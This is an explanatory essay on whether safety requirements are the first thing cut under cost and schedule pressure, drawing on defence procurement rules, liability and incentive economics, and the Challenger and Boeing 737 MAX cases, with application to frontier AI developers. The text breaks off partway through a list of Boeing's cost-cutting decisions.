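# Whether safety requirements are traded away first under cost and schedule pressure in AI development

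## What does it mean to trade away a safety requirement?

A safety requirement is a stated condition that a system, or the work of developing it, must meet to prevent or limit harm. Aviation, weapons, spaceflight and artificial intelligence all have them. For example, an aircraft must carry fire extinguishers, a rocket must pass a set number of engine tests, and a company must check an AI model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Many of these requirements are features, tests or rules that help only if an unlikely bad event occurs, but they take money, time or computing power, or add weight, from the start. A common complaint about large engineering programmes is that managers give up such protections first when money or time runs short. Critics now make the same complaint about frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

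Nobody can test whether safety requirements are traded away first without defining "traded away" and "first". Much of the vocabulary for this comes from US defence procurement, where officials write requirements down, name who may relax them and publish part of the record.

### Cost, schedule and performance

A programme manager is responsible for a programme's cost, schedule and performance. The Section 809 Panel, an advisory group on defence procurement, described these in 2019 as the classic measures of a programme, compared with a baseline that senior officials have approved. Improving one tends to worsen the others. For example, thicker armour makes a vehicle heavier, so it needs a bigger engine, which costs money and takes time to test. A design trade-off is a decision to accept less of one property to get more of another, or to save money or time.

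The panel's three-item list does not include safety as a separate item. The Department of Defense's main standard on the subject, *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012), defines system safety as the use of engineering and management methods to reach acceptable risk within the constraints of operational effectiveness, suitability, time and cost. Risk is "acceptable" under the standard if the responsible official is willing to accept it without further mitigation.

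The rules expect trade-offs that affect safety, so making one is not in itself a breach. The programme manager also has a clear conflict of roles. AcqNotes, a reference site for defence procurement, notes that the programme manager must provide the budget, schedule and staff for safety work, and the same manager's cost and schedule results are reported to superiors.

### Thresholds, and who may relax them

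A military requirement usually has two values. AcqNotes' *Key Performance Parameters* defines the threshold as the minimum acceptable level and the objective as the level the user would like. The gap between them is called the trade space. If an aircraft has a threshold range of 600 km and an objective of 800 km, the manager can settle for 700 km and still meet the requirement, but not for 550 km.

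In US military programmes, a few requirements are designated key performance parameters, which the programme must meet and its manager cannot relax alone. Missing the threshold for one cancels that requirement's official approval and can lead to a review of the whole programme. AcqNotes advises programmes to limit themselves to about five, so most requirements, and presumably most safety requirements, lack this protection. Under the 2018 rules, four were mandatory: survivability, force protection, energy and sustainment. Safety from accidents was not one of them, but it was covered in other ways, including by MIL-STD-882E and a separate weapon safety review that the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCIDS Manual* (2018) provided for.

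That manual governed the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, the process through which the armed services got their requirements approved. According to the manual, performance figures were likely to change as a programme learned more. But to change one, a service had to send the revised document back to the approving authority, and a full review could take up to 103 days. I think the delay had some value because it made requirements harder to relax, though the Pentagon has since decided that it was too long.

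In November 2025 the department, by then using the name Department of War, ordered the end of that system. The Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) handed most approvals back to the individual services and told them to give procurement staff more freedom to trade performance for speed or lower cost. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* lets managers trade requirements within set limits and take larger trades to new Capability Trade Councils. It also makes the technical experts who certify weapons accountable to programme leaders called portfolio acquisition executives, and requires those experts to help reduce the testing needed for certification. All the Air Force's programme executive officers took the title of portfolio acquisition executive on 4 July 2026, according to AFACPO's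 *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026). Joint Base San Antonio reported that the Secretary of War said these executives decide trade-offs between cost, schedule and performance, with priority for time to field.

According to a supplier's summary, Carahsoft's *Memorandum Transforming the Defense Acquisition System into the Warfighting Acquisition System*, the new executives may waive technical standards unless statute or safety requires them. If the summary is accurate, safety keeps some protection on paper. The best-documented defence cases arose earlier, under the slower rules.

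### Accepting a known risk

Accident hazards have a procedure of their own, which ends in risk acceptance: a formal decision by someone in authority to operate with a known hazard that has not gone away. Under MIL-STD-882E, analysts first rate how bad the accident could be. The top category, "catastrophic", covers a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more. They then rate how likely it is, on a scale that runs from "frequent" down to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. A table turns the two ratings into a risk level. A catastrophic accident that is "remote", meaning unlikely but possible during the life of an item, counts as a serious risk. If analysts rate the same accident "improbable", the risk is medium. (These categories come from the 2012 text; GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice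 System Safety* (2023) lists an amended edition as the current one.)

The level of a risk determines who can accept it. Slides from NDIA (2014), the defence industry's association, quote the Pentagon instruction then in force. Under it, the service's top procurement official accepted high risks, a programme executive officer accepted serious ones, and the programme manager accepted medium and low ones. A representative of the users also had to agree to high and serious risks, but not to the others.

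Together, these rules let a programme manager accept a hazard that could kill people, without the users' formal agreement, once analysts had judged the accident improbable enough. The decision then depends on a probability estimate, which for rare events is the least reliable number in the file. The highest severity category also covers both an accident that kills one person and an accident that kills ten thousand.

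### Safety, survivability and reliability

Defence sources use the terms safety, survivability and reliability, which outsiders easily confuse. MIL-STD-882E defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, illness, or damage to equipment or the environment, and the accidents it deals with are unintentional. Survivability is the ability of a military system and its crew to avoid or withstand enemy attack. The Pentagon's 1996 definition, reproduced in FAS's *Military Specifications and Standards*, refers to a man-made hostile environment. Reliability is the probability that a system performs without failure for a given time under given conditions.

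Reliability, safety and survivability don't guarantee one another. A missile that never leaves its launcher is unreliable but fairly safe. A rifle that fires every time, including when a soldier drops it, is reliable but dangerous. An aircraft can have an excellent peacetime accident record and still not be survivable in combat because it catches fire the first time it is hit.

Safety and survivability also overlap, since an extinguisher in a fuel bay works the same way whether a bullet or a worn pipe started the fire. The Pentagon has not always distinguished the two. *System Safety*, an archived Department of Defense web page, gives the collection of combat damage reports as an example of the system safety process, although the stated aims of collecting them include better survivability.

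Much of the defence evidence concerns survivability and reliability, so applying it to safety requires an argument. For survivability, the argument is fairly good. Protection against enemy fire adds weight and expense immediately but helps only if someone shoots at the aircraft, which doesn't happen to most aircraft in most years. Survivability was also a mandatory key performance parameter, so if programmes cut it anyway, formal status alone does little to protect a requirement.

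Reliability is a poorer stand-in for safety because breakdowns are frequent, so the people who operate a system notice poor reliability within months. AcqNotes' *Sustainment Key Performance Parameter* lists reliability as a mandatory supporting attribute for the largest programmes. Evidence that programmes neglect it would suggest that managers neglect anything whose benefit arrives after delivery, whether or not the failures it prevents are rare. That explanation is broader than the one in the complaint.

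### Five ways a requirement gives way

Outright cancellation is only one possibility. In the list below the F-35 example is real and the others are illustrations.

- Engineers remove a feature: the F-35 programme took fire-protection parts out of the fighter to save weight.
- Officials lower a threshold: an ejection seat that had to work at ground level now has to work only above 100 metres.
- Managers shorten a test: evaluators get days with a new AI model where they had weeks with the previous one.
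- Someone in authority accepts a known hazard: flights continue with a fuel leak that engineers have found and not cured.
- The programme postpones a fix: the factory goes on delivering trucks with a weak brake and plans to replace it in a later batch.

The ways of trading away a safety requirement leave different traces. Lowering a threshold or signing a risk acceptance produces a document with a date and a name. Shortening a test may leave only a difference between the test plan and the report. Postponement is the hardest to classify, because delaying a fix year after year amounts to accepting the risk without anyone signing for it.

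Substituting a weaker safety measure can also hide the removal of a stronger one. MIL-STD-882E ranks protective measures from most to least effective: designing the hazard out, altering the design to reduce it, adding a protective device, adding a warning, and relying on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. A programme that replaces a protective device with a written procedure still has an entry under "mitigation", even though the standard ranks procedures as less effective.

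A programme trades away a safety requirement when protection falls and the programme gains money, time or performance in return. Relaxing or removing a requirement is not a trade if the original threshold was needlessly strict or a new design has made the required feature redundant.

### What counts as a safety requirement at a frontier developer

AI development faces the same three pressures. Cost is mostly computing power and skilled staff, schedule is the release date, and performance is what the model can do. Five kinds of things can serve as safety requirements.

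Pre-release evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before the developer makes it available, for instance testing whether it can help someone break into computer networks. A safeguard, such as a filter, an access limit or a monitor, limits the harm a model can do or that people can use it for. Containment means running a model that is still being tested on isolated machines, without open internet access or working passwords, so that a mistake or an unwanted action has no effect outside them. Safety requirements also include the staff and computing power that a developer sets aside for safety work, and its published commitments, above all its safety framework, which sets out which risks require which safeguards.

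Cutting the staff or computing power for safety work does not always trade away a requirement. If a company has promised a certain share of its computing power to safety research, that promise is a requirement, and outsiders can check whether the company keeps it, at least in principle. If it has promised nothing, a smaller safety team may be a sign of pressure, but the company has not broken a stated requirement.

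"Safety" also has a broader meaning in AI than in MIL-STD-882E, because it includes deliberate misuse. A filter that stops people from getting help with a weapon has to work against people trying to get around it, and in that respect it is more like a survivability requirement than an accident-prevention one. Containment is closer to the older idea of safety as accident prevention. Reliability is separate from safety in AI too, because a model that always answers accurately is more useful to a criminal than one that makes mistakes.

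### Three readings of the claim

"Safety requirements are traded away first" can mean that safety requirements give way before others do, or that they give way more than their expected benefit justifies. People may also use the phrase loosely to mean that safety requirements often give way. Each of these claims can be true while the other two are false.

Showing that safety requirements are traded away first takes a dated record of everything the programme cut. Suppose a programme that is over budget or behind schedule drops a fire extinguisher, 50 km of range and a tenth of the planned purchase. A critic who reports only the extinguisher has shown that the programme cut safety, but not that it cut safety first. The record must also include what the programme kept, because if a third of all requirements concern safety, about a third of the cuts would fall on safety even if managers chose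 at random.

The claim about excess needs an estimate of value. In the simplest version, a measure is worth keeping when

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *C*

where *p*₀ is the probability of the accident without the measure, *p*₁ the probability with it, *L* the loss if the accident happens and *C* the full cost of the measure, including delay and lost performance. Take an extinguisher that costs $200,000 per aircraft, and put the loss of an aircraft and its crew at $100 million (both figures are invented). If the extinguisher lowers the lifetime probability of such a loss from 0.5% to 0.2%, its expected benefit is $300,000 and the programme should keep it. If it lowers the probability only from 0.3% to 0.2%, the benefit is $100,000 and dropping it is reasonable. A difference of two in a thousand reverses the answer, and hardly any programme can measure that before the fleet has flown for years. The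 outcome does not settle the matter either. A good decision can precede a crash, and a reckless one can go unpunished for decades.

Testing the claim about frequency requires counting how many safety requirements a group of programmes started with and how many they relaxed. The programmes must not have been chosen because they failed. Accident investigations are the richest source on how safety requirements come to be relaxed, but they are poorly suited to measuring how often this happens, because they begin only after something has gone wrong. They mostly omit programmes that relaxed the same requirements without an accident, as well as programmes that refused to relax them.

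## Why do protections against rare events lose design trade-offs?

A company can turn down a safety measure that is worth its price without making any mistake in its own accounts. An invented example shows how. A frontier developer is about to release a new model, and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the release will lead to an accident costing $10 billion, counting everybody's losses. A safeguard would halve that chance to 1 in 2,000. It would cost $3 million per release in staff, computing power and delay. The expected harm it prevents is

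(1/1,000 − 1/2,000) × $10 billion = $5 million

so the safeguard is worth buying, with $2 million to spare on average.

If the developer would bear only 40% of the loss and other people would bear the rest, its own expected saving would be 40% of $5 million, or $2 million. The safeguard costs $3 million, so the developer would decline it. The safeguard would pay for itself only if the developer bore at least 60% of the loss.

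With the same numbers, the safeguard can be the first thing cut. Suppose the developer has to cut $3 million from the release and must drop either the safeguard or a speed improvement that costs the same and brings in $4 million of revenue. The safeguard is worth only $2 million to the developer, so the developer drops it. If the revenue is a fair measure of what customers gain, the developer has dropped the more valuable of the two overall.

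### Harm that falls on other people

The simplest reason a company would bear only part of a loss is that it can't pay for the rest. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. A court can take no more than the $30,000, so that person treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one.

In Shavell's model, the efficient level of care is the one that minimises

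*x* + *p*(*x*)*ℓ*

where *x* is the cost of care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident at that level of care and *ℓ* the loss. A company that has assets *y* smaller than *ℓ*, and cares only about averages, minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead, so it takes too little care. If the developer in the example has $4 billion and no insurance, its share is 40%.

How much this matters depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company pays whenever it causes an accident, whatever precautions it took. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell found that the problem is smaller under negligence because proper care then removes the liability altogether, whereas under strict liability it only makes having to pay less likely. If a court would treat the safeguard as part of proper care, the expected costs per release in the example are these:

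| Who is counting | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | $10 million | $8 million |
| Developer under strict liability | $4 million | $5 million |
| Developer under negligence | $4 million | $3 million |

So the developer with $4 billion would buy the safeguard under a negligence rule. But this depends on the court knowing what proper care was. Courts have little settled practice to go by for a technology this new, and a developer that doubts the safeguard would count in its favour has less reason to pay for it.

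The kind of precaution matters too, as Dari Mattiacci (2003) pointed out. Suppose a different safeguard, such as a fast way to shut the model down, left the chance of an accident at 1 in 1,000 but cut the loss from $10 billion to $5 billion. It would also prevent $5 million of expected harm. But a developer with $4 billion would lose everything in an accident with or without it, so the safeguard would be worth nothing to that developer.

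Legal writers disagree about whether inability to pay leads frontier developers to underinvest in safety. An article on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) lists it as one of three main causes, alongside racing between companies and slow regulation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) found little evidence of the problem among the major developers and concluded that other distortions matter more.

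The size of the accident probably explains much of the disagreement. According to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, the biggest developers can cover many liabilities, but a major incident could overwhelm their finances. Insurers quoted in the report put the potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, although they also sell the cover. Insurance would currently cover little of the gap. The reinsurer Munich Re insures against errors by AI models for up to $50 million, half a percent of the loss in the example.

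Even a developer that could pay for all the harm it causes may not have to. Trout thinks it unlikely that courts would hold developers liable for various harms that arise when many AI agents interact, because it would be hard to show who caused them. Other losses never reach a court. Trout's example is an "AI Three Mile Island", named after the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant, which could devastate the whole industry. Competitors would bear part of the damage, and the developer responsible has no financial reason to take their losses into account. The Trump administration has now embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, and Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflict over who pays.

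Companies can also spend too little on preventing smaller harms. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The agencies pay when the chatbot gives bad legal advice, and the supplier gains from making the model safer only through the fees it negotiates with them. In this model, the supplier may spend too little on safety because it doesn't receive the full benefit through those fees. Competition among the agencies, however, generally makes them spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. This is evidence against the idea that competition always harms safety, but Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, so the result is weak evidence about a 1-in-1,000 accident.

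### Why experience does not correct the choice

A developer that wrongly declines the safeguard is unlikely to discover the mistake from its own accident record. Over 20 releases, the chance of having no accident is 0.999²⁰, or 98.0%, without the safeguard and 0.9995²⁰, or 99.0%, with it. The developer that goes without also saves $60 million, and its managers can point to the clean record as proof that they never needed the safeguard.

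A short record of releases without accidents is almost no evidence of how likely an accident is. If an outsider initially thinks the probability of an accident per release is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, then 20 releases without an accident should raise their confidence in the lower probability only from 50% to 50.25%.

Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three to work out what a clean record does show. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. If each operation carries a risk *r*, and the operations are independent, the chance that *n* of them all go well is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To find the highest risk that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, one sets

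(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05

For *n* above about 30, the solution is close to *r* = 3/*n*, so showing that a rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials with no events.

Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of an injured blood vessel. The results were still compatible with a risk as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another. Drug researchers also use the rule. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, was planned to include 1,250 patients, enough to show a rate of liver problems below 2.4 per 1,000 if none of them had any. The researchers expected a few cases, so they added comparison groups of patients who did not take the drug, but a developer has no comparison group for its releases.

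At one release a month, 3,000 releases would take 250 years. Even with the safeguard, and so a true accident rate of 1 in 2,000, a developer would have only a 22% chance of completing them all without an accident. The releases would also have to be alike, but a new model is more like a new surgical technique than another operation with the old one. Twenty releases without an accident are compatible with an accident risk of up to about 14% per release. Pre-release evaluation can provide thousands of trials much faster, but the results apply only to conditions that resemble the tests.

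People also handle very small probabilities badly. Trout, drawing on research by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, notes that people seem either to round them down to zero or to give them far too much weight. Giving them too much weight would favour the safeguard, so this bias doesn't always work against safety. But Trout reports that both firms and individuals tend to neglect catastrophic risks, although older firms in industries that have already had catastrophes tend to manage them better.

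Managers' careers are short compared with the time between accidents. Trout quotes the sociologist John Downer, who argues that managers hold a post for only a few years and answer to investors every quarter, so it is hard to hold anyone accountable for preventing very rare accidents. A manager who stayed for all 20 releases in the example would have a 98% chance of leaving with savings and no accident on their record. Colleagues may then start to treat the missing safeguard as normal, a process called normalisation of deviance.

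### Paying for what can be measured

The developer does not act as one person. It hires people, and pays and promotes them for some things and not others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built a model of an employee (the "agent") who has several tasks and an employer (the "principal") who can measure only some of them. The pay formula is

*w* = *αx* + *β*

where *w* is pay, *x* is measured performance, *α* is the reward for each unit of it and *β* is a fixed salary. If the employer can measure several tasks, each has its own *x* and its own *α*. The measurements contain random error, and the employee decides how much effort to put into each task.

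Suppose a team leader at the developer has to get the model out on time and also look for rare, dangerous failures. The employer can easily measure progress towards the release date. It can't measure how many accidents the team leader prevented, because it can't distinguish an accident that was prevented from one that would never have happened. It therefore doesn't tie any reward to the second task.

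Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people on a fixed salary will work up to some limit and don't mind how they divide their time within it. A team leader paid only a salary will therefore follow an AI developer's instructions to spend 30 hours a week on a release and 10 on safety. If the developer adds a bonus of $50 for every hour's worth of progress on the release, the team leader can earn $50 more for each hour moved from safety to the release, without working longer. The team leader will then move all 10 hours, without necessarily thinking safety is unimportant.

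An employee works on a task until the reward for another hour equals the burden of working it. If an hour is equally tiring on either task, the employee will work on both only when both pay the same. The unmeasurable task pays nothing extra, so the measurable one must pay nothing extra either. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that a fixed wage is then the best contract if the job is worthless without the unmeasured part. Their example was a building contractor whose courtesy and attention to detail the customer can't put into a contract.

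Where tasks compete less completely, some bonus can still make sense. For an employee who is indifferent to risk, the best reward rate in the model is

*α*₁ = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × *d*

Here *B*₁ is the value to the employer of an extra hour on the measured task, *B*₂ is the value of an extra hour on the unmeasured task, and *d* is the number of unmeasured hours that each extra measured hour displaces. (Holmstrom and Milgrom write *d* as a ratio of derivatives of the employee's cost of effort.) If an hour on the release is worth $100, an hour on safety is worth $200, and *d* is one half, the best bonus is zero.

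In the model, *B*₂ is the value to the employer, so a developer that bears 40% of the loss values the $200 hour of safety work at only $80. Its best bonus rises from zero to $60, and the team leader neglects safety more, even though the developer has designed the pay scheme correctly from its own point of view.

Much of the evidence that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite comes from sales work. In the electronics industry, the difficulty of measuring what each salesperson sold was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff or used independent agents. That fits the model, but it doesn't test how engineers treat safety work, which they may do out of professional pride or conscience whatever the bonus. An employer can measure activity instead of results, for example by counting the hours spent on safety tests. This helps, but staff may then do whatever adds to the count, as Holmstrom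 and Milgrom's example of teachers drilling pupils for standardised exams suggests.

They propose dividing the jobs instead, so that one person gets the easily measured tasks and strong incentives, and another gets the hard-to-measure tasks and weaker incentives. For an AI developer, that would mean having safety staff whose pay doesn't depend on the release date. This protects the time those staff spend looking for problems, but they may still lose the argument over delaying a release because of what they found.

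### Why prevention earns no credit

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) takes its title from a remark by an engineer at a car company. Over a decade, Repenning and Sterman conducted more than a dozen case studies in industries including cars, oil, chemicals and semiconductors, and built simulation models of what they saw. They studied maintenance and ways to improve working methods, and addressed safety only incidentally.

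In their account, output depends on how many hours people spend producing and on the capability of the process, which is how much each hour yields. Capability builds up slowly through maintenance, training and the removal of faults, and it declines without that work. When output falls short of a target, managers press for more. People give up breaks and work overtime, and when they have no spare time left, they start to skip maintenance and training.

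Moving time from prevention to production raises output at first, because the capability people built up earlier is still there. Repenning and Sterman call this interval a grace period. Then machines start to break down and faults pile up, so output falls and the gap to the target widens again. Managers apply more pressure, people cut prevention further, and the loop repeats. Repenning and Sterman call this pattern the capability trap.

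The developer from the example might have a team whose members each spend 30 hours a week building the model and 10 hours maintaining their tools and tracing the causes of faults. If an hour of building yields one unit of work, each person produces 30 units a week. The manager cuts the 10 hours to 2 and moves the rest to building, which raises output to 38 units. If capability then shrinks by 2% a week, output falls below the original 30 in the twelfth week. After almost three months of higher output, the cut is no longer an obvious cause of the decline.

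Managers may even come to believe the opposite of what happened. In an illustration from Repenning and Sterman, managers think their staff are slacking and demand the equivalent of six more productive hours a week from each. The staff find two hours by working harder and free the other four by skipping training and improvement work. The managers see the six-hour gain but not how the staff achieved it, so they overestimate the effect of their toughness threefold. When performance later falls, they conclude that people are slacking again. The company also promotes people who rescue troubled projects, and they tend to favour others like themselves.

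Some organisations did escape this trap. The chemical company Du Pont was spending 10 to 30% more on maintenance than the industry leaders, relative to the value of its plants, and its equipment was running 10 to 15% less of the time. A team there turned a model of the trap into a game for staff, in which players who invested in planned maintenance saw results get worse before they got better. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, while they rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that had not. The plants were not assigned at random, so better management may explain part of the difference.

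BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, adopted the same approach in 1994, and its maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months. The managers had expected this increase from playing the game and carried on. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58, and safety incidents and lost hours fell to a quarter of their earlier level.

These cases support the broader explanation, raised earlier for reliability, that managers neglect anything with a delayed benefit. But it is harder to learn from dropping protection against rare events than from skipping maintenance. A neglected pump breaks within months or years, and a company that keeps records can connect the breakdown to the neglect, as Du Pont did. A developer that drops a safeguard against a 1-in-1,000 accident also sees its cost and schedule figures improve, but the accident that might teach it to keep the safeguard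 will probably not happen within anybody's career. However, dropping the safeguard doesn't make the next release harder to finish, so it doesn't create pressure for further cuts, as skipping maintenance does.

### When dropping a protection is right

Programmes should not keep every protection, because money, time and weight have other uses, some of which also save lives. A rescue helicopter that carries less fire protection can carry more fuel and reach more people. Advocates of the fire protection who count only deaths by fire leave out the people the helicopter can't reach because it carries less fuel.

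The developer's safeguard could be rejected on the same grounds. Suppose the $10 billion loss consists of 1,000 deaths, valued at $10 million each. Halving the chance of the accident then saves half a life per release on average. Suppose also that fitting the safeguard delays the release by a week, beyond the delay already included in the $3 million, and that hospitals would use the model to prevent one death a week. Dropping the safeguard is then right even before counting the money, because the delay leads to one death while the safeguard prevents half a death on average.

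If hospitals would prevent only one death every ten weeks, the developer should instead keep the safeguard. The extra delay would then result in an average of 0.1 additional deaths, valued at $1 million. This brings the safeguard's full cost to $4 million, which is less than the $5 million of harm it prevents.

We can separate these cases by comparing full cost with expected benefit, as we did earlier for the aircraft extinguisher. Shavell (2000), in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, calls a precaution that passes this test cost-justified. Dropping a protection is sound only if the protection fails the test when the cost includes the best other use of the resources and the benefit includes harm prevented to everyone. The trade is bad if it looks sound only because the developer ignores other people's losses, as in the original example, where the $3 million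 cost exceeds the $2 million benefit to the developer but not the $5 million benefit to everyone.

Lives saved elsewhere count in favor of dropping a safeguard only if dropping it saves them. A developer that drops a safeguard to release a medical model to hospitals a week sooner has a case, but a much weaker one if the hospitals won't be ready to use the model for another six months, because the earlier release then saves nobody.

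As with the extinguisher, a small change in the probability can determine whether the safeguard is worth buying. If the chance of an accident without it is 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, and the safeguard still halves that chance, the expected benefit drops to $2.5 million and the safeguard is no longer worth its cost. The break-even probability is about 1 in 1,670. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 5,000 releases without an accident to show that the true probability was below that.

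The developer also cannot play safe by assuming the highest risk that its record allows. After 20 clean releases that would be 14%, which would justify paying up to $700 million for the safeguard. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns against using upper limits this way in decisions and recommends combining the record with everything else known about the risk. For a new AI model, that means test results, near misses and expert judgement, from which informed people can easily reach risk estimates that differ by a factor of two. A manager who wants to drop the safeguard needs only to argue that the risk is 1 in 2,000, and the developer could not realistically build up a record that would settle the matter.

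## How did lowered standards become normal in spaceflight and civil aviation?

In the earlier examples, the developer weighs a cost against a benefit and then decides. Accident investigators often find instead that years of small changes, most of them reasonable to the people who made them, had removed a safety margin before anyone needed it. The engineer Jens Rasmussen and the sociologist Diane Vaughan both tried to explain how this happens, and neither explanation requires anyone to choose danger knowingly.

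### Drifting towards the limit

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described work as moving within a space with three boundaries. One is the point beyond which the organisation fails economically, and another is the point beyond which people have more work than they will accept. The third is the limit of acceptable performance, and crossing it can cause an accident.

Inside the boundaries there are many ways to do a job, and people keep trying small variations, which Rasmussen compared to the random movements of molecules in a gas. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for the way that takes the least effort, so the variations that last are mostly the cheaper or easier ones. The work therefore moves towards the limit of safe operation. Safety campaigns push it back, but in Rasmussen's view only while someone keeps them up.

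The safety limit is also harder to see than the other two. Overspending shows up in the accounts, and workers know when a shift is exhausting, but people may discover the safety limit only by crossing it.

Backup protections can hide the movement toward lower standards. A hazardous plant normally has several layers of defence, so neglecting one has no visible effect. Rasmussen concluded that such defences tend to degrade over time if the pressure to save money dominates. In an invented example, a chemical plant has three independent defences that each fail 1 time in 100 when needed, so all three fail together 1 time in a million. A different department looks after each defence, and each department saves money in a way that raises its defence's failure rate to 1 in 10. Each assumes the other two defences are intact, so it calculates that the chance of all three failing has risen to 1 in 100,000,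 when it has actually risen to 1 in 1,000.

Rasmussen found this pattern in the loss of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that capsized outside Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. Heavy equipment added by a shipyard, overloaded lorries and too many passengers had made the ship less stable. Managers had moved it to a port where the berth required a different docking procedure, and crews were short of time. The people responsible worked in different departments and companies, and each was trying to save money in their own area. Rasmussen thought that preventing the final mistake would only have delayed such an accident, because another ordinary slip would have caused it later.

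He also had doubts about just adding more margin, since people tend to adapt and use it up. He preferred to make the limit visible to the people working near it and let them practise dealing with it.

The model is easier to illustrate than to test. It has no units, so nobody can use it to measure how close an organisation is to the limit or how fast it is moving. An organisation that stayed safe for fifty years would also fit the model if its safety campaigns were strong enough. Rasmussen's evidence for the drift came from court reports on disasters, including the Bhopal gas leak and Chernobyl.

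### *Challenger*

Vaughan developed the idea of normalisation of deviance in a 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with an older explanation, the "amoral calculator", in which managers break a safety rule when they calculate that they will come out ahead. In Vaughan's account, the people who approved the launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe.

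Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the shuttle's booster rockets against hot gas. After some flights, engineers found that rings had eroded, and they documented this openly. Erosion was at first a departure from the standard, but each safe return with damaged rings seemed to confirm that the design could tolerate it, and over several years erosion came to look normal.

This reasoning had some basis, because a seal that survives some damage does have some margin. But the flights were weak evidence of how much. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, and by the method used earlier for clean records, that record is compatible with a risk of up to about 12% per flight.

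The record was even less useful for the launch on 28 January 1986, because the forecast was below freezing and no shuttle had taken off in such cold. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, held an emergency teleconference with NASA and argued against launching because they feared the O-rings would fail in the cold. Managers overruled them. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

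Barkett and colleagues emphasise that the burden of proof had moved. Originally, a launch could go ahead only if people had established that it was safe. Under pressure from repeated schedule delays, the people who wanted to stop the launch had to prove that it was unsafe. Suppose engineers put the chance of a seal failure at one in five. They can't show that the launch is safe, but they can't prove that it will fail either. The shuttle would stay on the ground under the original rule but fly under the reversed one, on the same evidence. The burden of proof can shift without anyone lowering a threshold or removing a part, so the change may not appear in the programme's written requirements.

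### The Boeing 737 MAX

*Challenger* was lost after a decision about a single launch, whereas pressure on the Boeing 737 MAX program affected the aircraft's design. Two 737 MAX airliners crashed, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Much of the public evidence comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation that collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records.

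Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo. It wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which costs airlines money. According to the House report, as quoted by the aviation news site AirInsight, a December 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines would have forced Boeing to cut the price of each MAX it delivered to the airline by at least $1 million if the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had required simulator training.

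The MAX's engines were larger than its predecessor's and made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which automatically pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser on the tail. According to Barkett and colleagues, Boeing first designed it to act only in rare situations, when the nose was pitched steeply upward. In March 2016, the programme's general manager and chief engineer approved a redesign that gave MCAS more authority at low speed.

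The engineers made the change that made MCAS more dangerous because they were trying to meet a safety requirement, the certification standard for how the aircraft behaves near a stall. The pressure to save money shows more clearly in the protections that Boeing didn't put around the software.

MCAS took its readings from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. In 2015, a Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing delivered the aircraft with the single-sensor design anyway. It expected pilots to correct any malfunction, although most didn't know the system existed. Within hours of the 2016 redesign's approval, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't learn of the redesign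 until after the Lion Air crash. The committee found it unclear whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

Boeing had some evidence that relying on pilots was risky. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and he judged the condition catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds.

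Boeing's records also give reasons for several other decisions:

- In 2012, to lower costs, Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the programme's regression testing of its electronics, which means repeating earlier tests after a change to check that everything still works.
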